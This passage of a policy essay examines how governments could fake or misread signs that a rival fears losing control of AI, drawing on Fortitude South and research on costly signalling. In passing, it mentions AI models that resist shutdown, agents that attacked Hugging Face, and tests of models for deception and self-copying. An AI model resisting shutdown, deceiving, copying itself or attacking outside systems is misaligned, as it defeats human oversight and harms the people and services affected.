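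How much an offer reveals depends on its terms and on who makes it. Suppose a government proposes that nobody train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, one of the thresholds in China's draft export rules. According to estimates cited by ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵. Chinese developers could therefore use about five times as much computing power before reaching the limit, while the leading American developers have probably passed it already. A Chinese government would be glad to propose this limit even if it had no fear of losing control, whereas an American government that proposed it would be giving up a great deal.

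A freeze at each country's present level would preserve the American lead, so an American offer to freeze would be weak evidence that its government fears losing control of AI. A Chinese offer would be much better evidence, because China would be agreeing to stay behind.

A government can also make a generous offer because it expects a refusal. To rule this out, it could pass a law that halts the largest training runs automatically once its rival has done the same, then invite inspectors into one data centre before the talks begin. If the rival accepted, a government that was only pretending would be bound by a pause it did not want.

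Neither government appears to have made such an offer in public. Each could also act alone on a narrower measure and forbid its companies to let AI systems train their successors unless people approve each step. That would slow one especially dangerous kind of work and leave most development alone. Beijing could begin with Z.AI's Touch High Project, and Washington with OpenAI and Anthropic.

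## How indices are staged and misread

A government can read what foreign analysts publish about it and learn which acts they would accept as evidence that it fears losing control of AI. Jervis warned in 1970 that an index loses value once the observed state knows others are reading it, because the state can then produce the behaviour for show. The danger is greatest when observers think an index can't be faked, because they will have stopped checking it.

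Suppose, as in the earlier example of appointments, that a fearful government promotes a worried official 60% of the time, and any other government does so by chance 5% of the time. Observers learn to rely on such promotions. A government feigning fear then notices which appointments foreign diplomats ask about and starts promoting worried officials half the time.

| Step | Promotion if the government is afraid | Promotion if it is feigning | What an observer who began with even odds concludes from a promotion |
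|---|---|---|---|
| Observers rely on promotions | 60% | 5% | 92% likely to be afraid |
| The feigning government stages them, and nobody notices | 60% | 50% | Still 92%, though 55% would be right |
| Observers notice and discount them | 60% | 50% | 55% |

Pretending works best in the middle step. A government that is really afraid loses most in the last step, because hardly anyone still believes the same sincere promotion that once persuaded almost everyone.

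An index can keep some value even when governments can stage it. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee 2006) models an attacker who divides resources between a real target and a decoy, and a defender who sees only an unreliable sign of the division. If the defender ignored the sign, the attacker would stop wasting resources on the decoy, and the sign would become informative again. The defender therefore does best to keep giving it some weight. Similarly, if foreign analysts ignored every promotion, a feigning government would have no reason to stage one. This argument applies only when staging takes resources, so it doesn't show that speeches are informative.

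Deception continues in this model even when surveillance improves. When the sign is very revealing, the attacker feints only some of the time, but when he does, he puts more than half of his resources into misdirection. Governments that inspect each other closely might likewise meet fewer but more elaborate pretences. The comparison is loose, because the attacker always wants the defender to mistake his plan for the opposite one, whereas a frightened government and one faking fear often both want to look afraid.

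### The false army of 1944

For their June 1944 invasion of German-occupied France, the Allies chose Normandy over the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. A deception called Fortitude South then presented the Normandy landings as a prelude to a much larger invasion at Calais.

In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (1980), Daniel, Herbig and colleagues distinguish deceptions that confuse the target from deceptions that convince it of one wrong answer. Fortitude South was mainly of the second kind. The wider Allied plan, Bodyguard, also spread confusion by threatening Scandinavia, Italy, southern France and the eastern Mediterranean.

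An army needs radio to move and supply its divisions, so German intelligence had good reason to treat radio traffic as an index of where the divisions were. The Allies invented an American army group near Dover under General George Patton and sent large volumes of coded messages in its name for the Germans to intercept. Hendricks and McAfee also describe inflatable tanks, plywood aircraft, real manoeuvres nearby and a bombing campaign that dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy.

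German spies in Britain confirmed the story because British intelligence controlled them. The most important, Juan Pujol, had invented a network of 27 sub-agents. On 9 June, three days after the landings, he reported that Normandy was a diversion. In late July the Germans told him he had won the Iron Cross.

Nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the landings. Hendricks and McAfee say the ruse held for several critical days, while Daniel and colleagues say powerful forces waited there for six weeks. The ruse was still only a partial success, because Hitler and most of his generals expected the main attack at Calais but spread their forces from Belgium to Cherbourg anyway.

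The deception required approval from the highest authorities, a small staff of specialists to plan it, and ordinary troops to act it out. The Allies also had to limit what the Germans could see, which they did by dominating the air over England and controlling the enemy's agents. They could read enough German messages to find out whether their lies had worked. Daniel and colleagues treat such feedback as a key element of successful deception.

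It helped that the Germans already expected an attack at Calais. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, concludes that deceptions seldom fail when they reinforce what the target believes, because people explain away the evidence that doesn't fit. In his most extreme example, also from the British operation, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the agents it had turned to make the others look more reliable. The Germans went on trusting the agent however blatantly he misbehaved.

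Fortitude South could last only a short time, because an army that never attacks becomes harder to believe in. Suppose a German analyst was 90% sure that a second invasion was coming, and thought that if so, it had a 5% chance of starting each day. After six weeks without a second landing, he should have been only about 51% sure. The Allies also needed Patton in France, where he was commanding a real army by August.

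Fortitude South, the Allied deception plan for the Normandy landings, had achieved most of its purpose once enough troops were ashore. A government that feigns fear of AI has no such endpoint, because the catastrophe it claims to fear may never come. If it wanted to slow its rival through a ten-year agreement, it would have to keep staging orders, appointments and tests for ten years, and either let new officials into the secret or hide it from them.

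### Staging the four AI indices

| Index | Cheapest way to stage it | Trace the staging would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Internal directive | Write one alarming page and let a known foreign agent find it | The page reaches foreigners through a single channel, and the officials it names go on working as before |
| Personnel decision | Give a famous, worried scientist a grand title | Companies release models before her office has seen them |
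| Safety compute | Relabel work that the laboratories already do | The safety total jumps, but nobody else has fewer chips |
| Delay to a national champion | Claim credit for a model that is late anyway | The company knew it would miss the date before it received an order |

The staged delay is probably the hardest to detect, because AI companies often miss their own deadlines. Beijing could have announced that it was holding back Z.AI's GLM-5.5 out of caution, although Reuters' sources blamed American restrictions for the missed date. Washington could have taken credit when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither government would have given anything up by making the claim. To test such a claim, a foreign analyst would ask what the regulator wanted the company to fix, whether customers heard of the delay before the regulator acted, and whether the company released the model as soon as its engineers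 had solved their own problem.

A directive is easy to forge, but the correspondence around a real one is hard to fake because each reply has to match what its supposed author was doing that week. Foreigners who obtain the directive without the correspondence can check only whether it looks right.

The best evidence that a government's commitments on personnel and safety compute are real is what other people lose because of them. If the new official can stop a release, companies will lobby against her or hire her former colleagues. If the safety reserve is real, someone on another team will complain about the queue for chips. Such complaints are a bureaucracy's equivalent of the visible signs of real tanks, which Fortitude South had to imitate with dummies.

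Observers can easily read too much into a missing trail of implementation. Frightened governments also issue orders and appoint officials that people ignore. OpenAI's safety team went short of the chips it was promised, though the company's leaders may have meant the promise. A missing trail shows that a policy isn't working, which is some evidence that the government is pretending to be afraid but much better evidence that its administration is weak.

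### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Staging works only if the other side is watching the staged behaviour, and leaders often aren't. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares three accounts of how states judge an adversary's long-term intentions. In the first, observers watch costly acts, such as a withdrawal from a foreign war. In the second, they watch military capabilities, especially unilateral cuts. In the third, which Yarhi-Milo proposes, they attend to whatever their own beliefs, jobs and experiences make prominent.

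She tested these ideas on British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and on American assessments of the Soviet Union under President Carter and during President Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her own idea fitted the evidence best. Leaders gave great weight to vivid information, above all their impressions of the people they had met. Intelligence agencies relied on the adversary's weapons, which they had spent years learning to count.

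The Reagan case shows how far leaders' personal impressions can diverge from intelligence agencies' assessments. In 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". He first met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985, and they met again in Reykjavik, Washington and Moscow. In Moscow in 1988 a reporter asked Reagan whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, and he said he had been talking about another time. Secretary of State George Shultz, who also dealt with Gorbachev in person, came to a similar view. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until late 1987, remained suspicious, and the intelligence agencies kept stressing that the Soviet Union was modernising its nuclear forces.

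Gorbachev was also making sacrifices in these years. In December 1987 he signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States and admitted American inspectors, and in May 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan. The meetings and the sacrifices came so close together that nobody can fully separate their effects on Reagan. But Weinberger could see the same sacrifices, which suggests that they were not enough to convince an observer on their own.

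Yarhi-Milo deliberately leaves aside whether the observers were right, because judging that would require knowing what Soviet and German leaders intended. Her study therefore can't show whether leaders or agencies judge better. *The Personal Touch* (2012), her earlier article with Todd Hall, examines personal impressions as a basis for judging sincerity. The best-known warning about trusting such impressions is Neville Chamberlain's first meeting with Hitler, in September 1938. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word", but German troops occupied Prague six months later.

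In early December 2026, Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time in a year. Trump had spoken of "joint guardrails" the day after the Shenzhen meeting, although Beijing had published no new order and delayed no model. He may have learned something in private, or he may have been responding to Xi's manner, which Xi could easily stage and Trump's advisers would find hard to dispute. American intelligence agencies, which can count Chinese chips and data centres, might make the opposite mistake and treat each new one as evidence that Beijing isn't afraid.

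According to Yarhi-Milo, people who already distrust a rival tend to attribute its reassuring acts to deception, or to economic or domestic motives. These explanations are sometimes correct. There is good evidence, for example, that Beijing delayed chatbots in 2023 for the sake of censorship. But an American who gives that explanation becomes a suspect judge if he can't name any Chinese delay that he would explain differently.

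Heuer also notes that analysts can misread evidence by taking it one piece at a time. A classified American review of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war found that analysts had hurriedly compared each day's report with the previous day's and rarely looked at the evidence as a whole. An analyst who reads about one Chinese appointment in March and one new safety test in June may dismiss each, although the two together would have made him reconsider.

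Officials who know the famous deceptions will probably overestimate how often governments stage indices. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they remember examples, and historians write many more books about Fortitude South than about operations in which nobody tried to deceive anyone.

### What the experiments found

Experiments can separate influences that occur together in real diplomacy. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to test how people's existing outlook affects their interpretation of costly reassurance. Those who had needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so the costly signals drove opinions further apart.

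The same evidence can widen a disagreement if one person dismisses it. Suppose one American thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing really fears losing control of AI, and another puts the chance at 60%. Both learn of a Chinese delay that is six times as likely if the fear is real as if it is pretended. If both accept that ratio, they move to 60% and 90%, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 30. If the first decides that the delay is not evidence either way, he stays at 20% while the second still moves to 90%, and the gap grows to 70 points.

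Observers also believe signs of hostility more readily than signs of conciliation. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment in which a representative sample of the American public took the mobilisation of a small part of another country's army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If people read AI policy in the same way, one new Chinese data centre could outweigh a long Chinese pause. A government that fears losing control of AI might well do both, and observers could then overlook its fear.

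Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible*, tried to isolate the effect of a single costly signal, which in practice is nearly always mixed with others. Participants playing the sender behaved roughly as the theory predicts, with those who had more resolve being more willing to pay a cost up front, but those playing the receiver did not give the payments the weight the theory predicts.

Quek's later paper on the four types of cost also included experiments. With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. A government that reserves 5% of its chips for safety may therefore get no credit from foreigners, even if it is sincere. Reducible costs were the exception, so the government might do better with manual backups for the power grid, a kind of preparation that seems to persuade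 people without an enormous sacrifice.

Surveys of the American public don't show how a minister or a professional analyst would react, since officials know more and lose more by being wrong. But many of the officials in the archives that Yarhi-Milo read also disregarded costly acts. Because the experiments and the archives have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion, it is fair to think that governments would often misread real evidence of fear about AI.

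### Rules for observers

Analysts can guard against the first of these errors by writing down in advance what each possible finding would mean. Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is due to report by early February 2027. A Chinese analyst could decide now that the report would be five times as likely to propose holding back models that resist shutdown if the administration feared losing control of AI than if it feared only hackers. He could also decide that a report confined to hacks and breaches would be slight evidence against that fear. An American analyst could do the same for China's planned safety standard for AI agents, which might require developers to prove before release that they can contain an agent. Either analyst could still revise his estimates later, but he would have to explain why.

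Evidence from before anyone was watching deserves extra weight, because nobody had a reason to stage it. Old procurement notices, job advertisements and budgets are good sources. For China and the United States, the spring of 2026 is a sensible dividing line, because the Trump administration returned to talks on AI then. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for deception and self-copying well before that, but it published the results, so foreigners were already part of the audience. Old evidence also goes out of date, so a 2024 budget is little help in judging Washington's fears under a different president.

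Indices that separate agencies run are harder to stage together. If each agency involved in a pretence has a 90% chance of keeping the secret for a year, one agency has a 73% chance of keeping it for three years, but four agencies that leak independently have only a 28% chance of all keeping it that long. In practice a disciplined government would do better, and a divided one worse. The observer should also look for an office that coordinates the agencies. The Allies needed one in London in 1944, and a government that staged all four AI indices would probably need something similar.

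Heuer recommends that intelligence organisations consider a special staff to look for deception, because better collection and greater alertness are often not enough. People whose job is to find deception may find it everywhere, so they should have to describe in advance how a staged index would differ from a real one, and report when they do not find that difference.

It also helps to keep some indices private. CSET has published lists of costly signals about AI, and such lists are as useful to governments that are faking concern as to honest ones that want rivals to believe them. An agency that has found a revealing habit in a foreign ministry, such as when its model testers go home during a release, should keep it out of speeches and widely read papers.

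The last precaution is to apply the same test to one's own government. An American who takes the lack of Chinese delays as proof that Beijing is pretending should remember that Washington announced no order to stop OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If he explains this by the limits of American law, he should also ask what limits the Chinese regulator faces. A Chinese analyst who calls Trump's guardrails empty for lacking details should check whether Xi's statements on human control have any.

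Observers can also improve their estimates by looking at their own government. An American official may know of colleagues who were frightened by a model and still failed to delay it, because a lawyer objected or the budget had already been approved. If that happened in four cases out of five, she has a rough idea of how often real fear in a large government leaves nothing for a foreigner to see.
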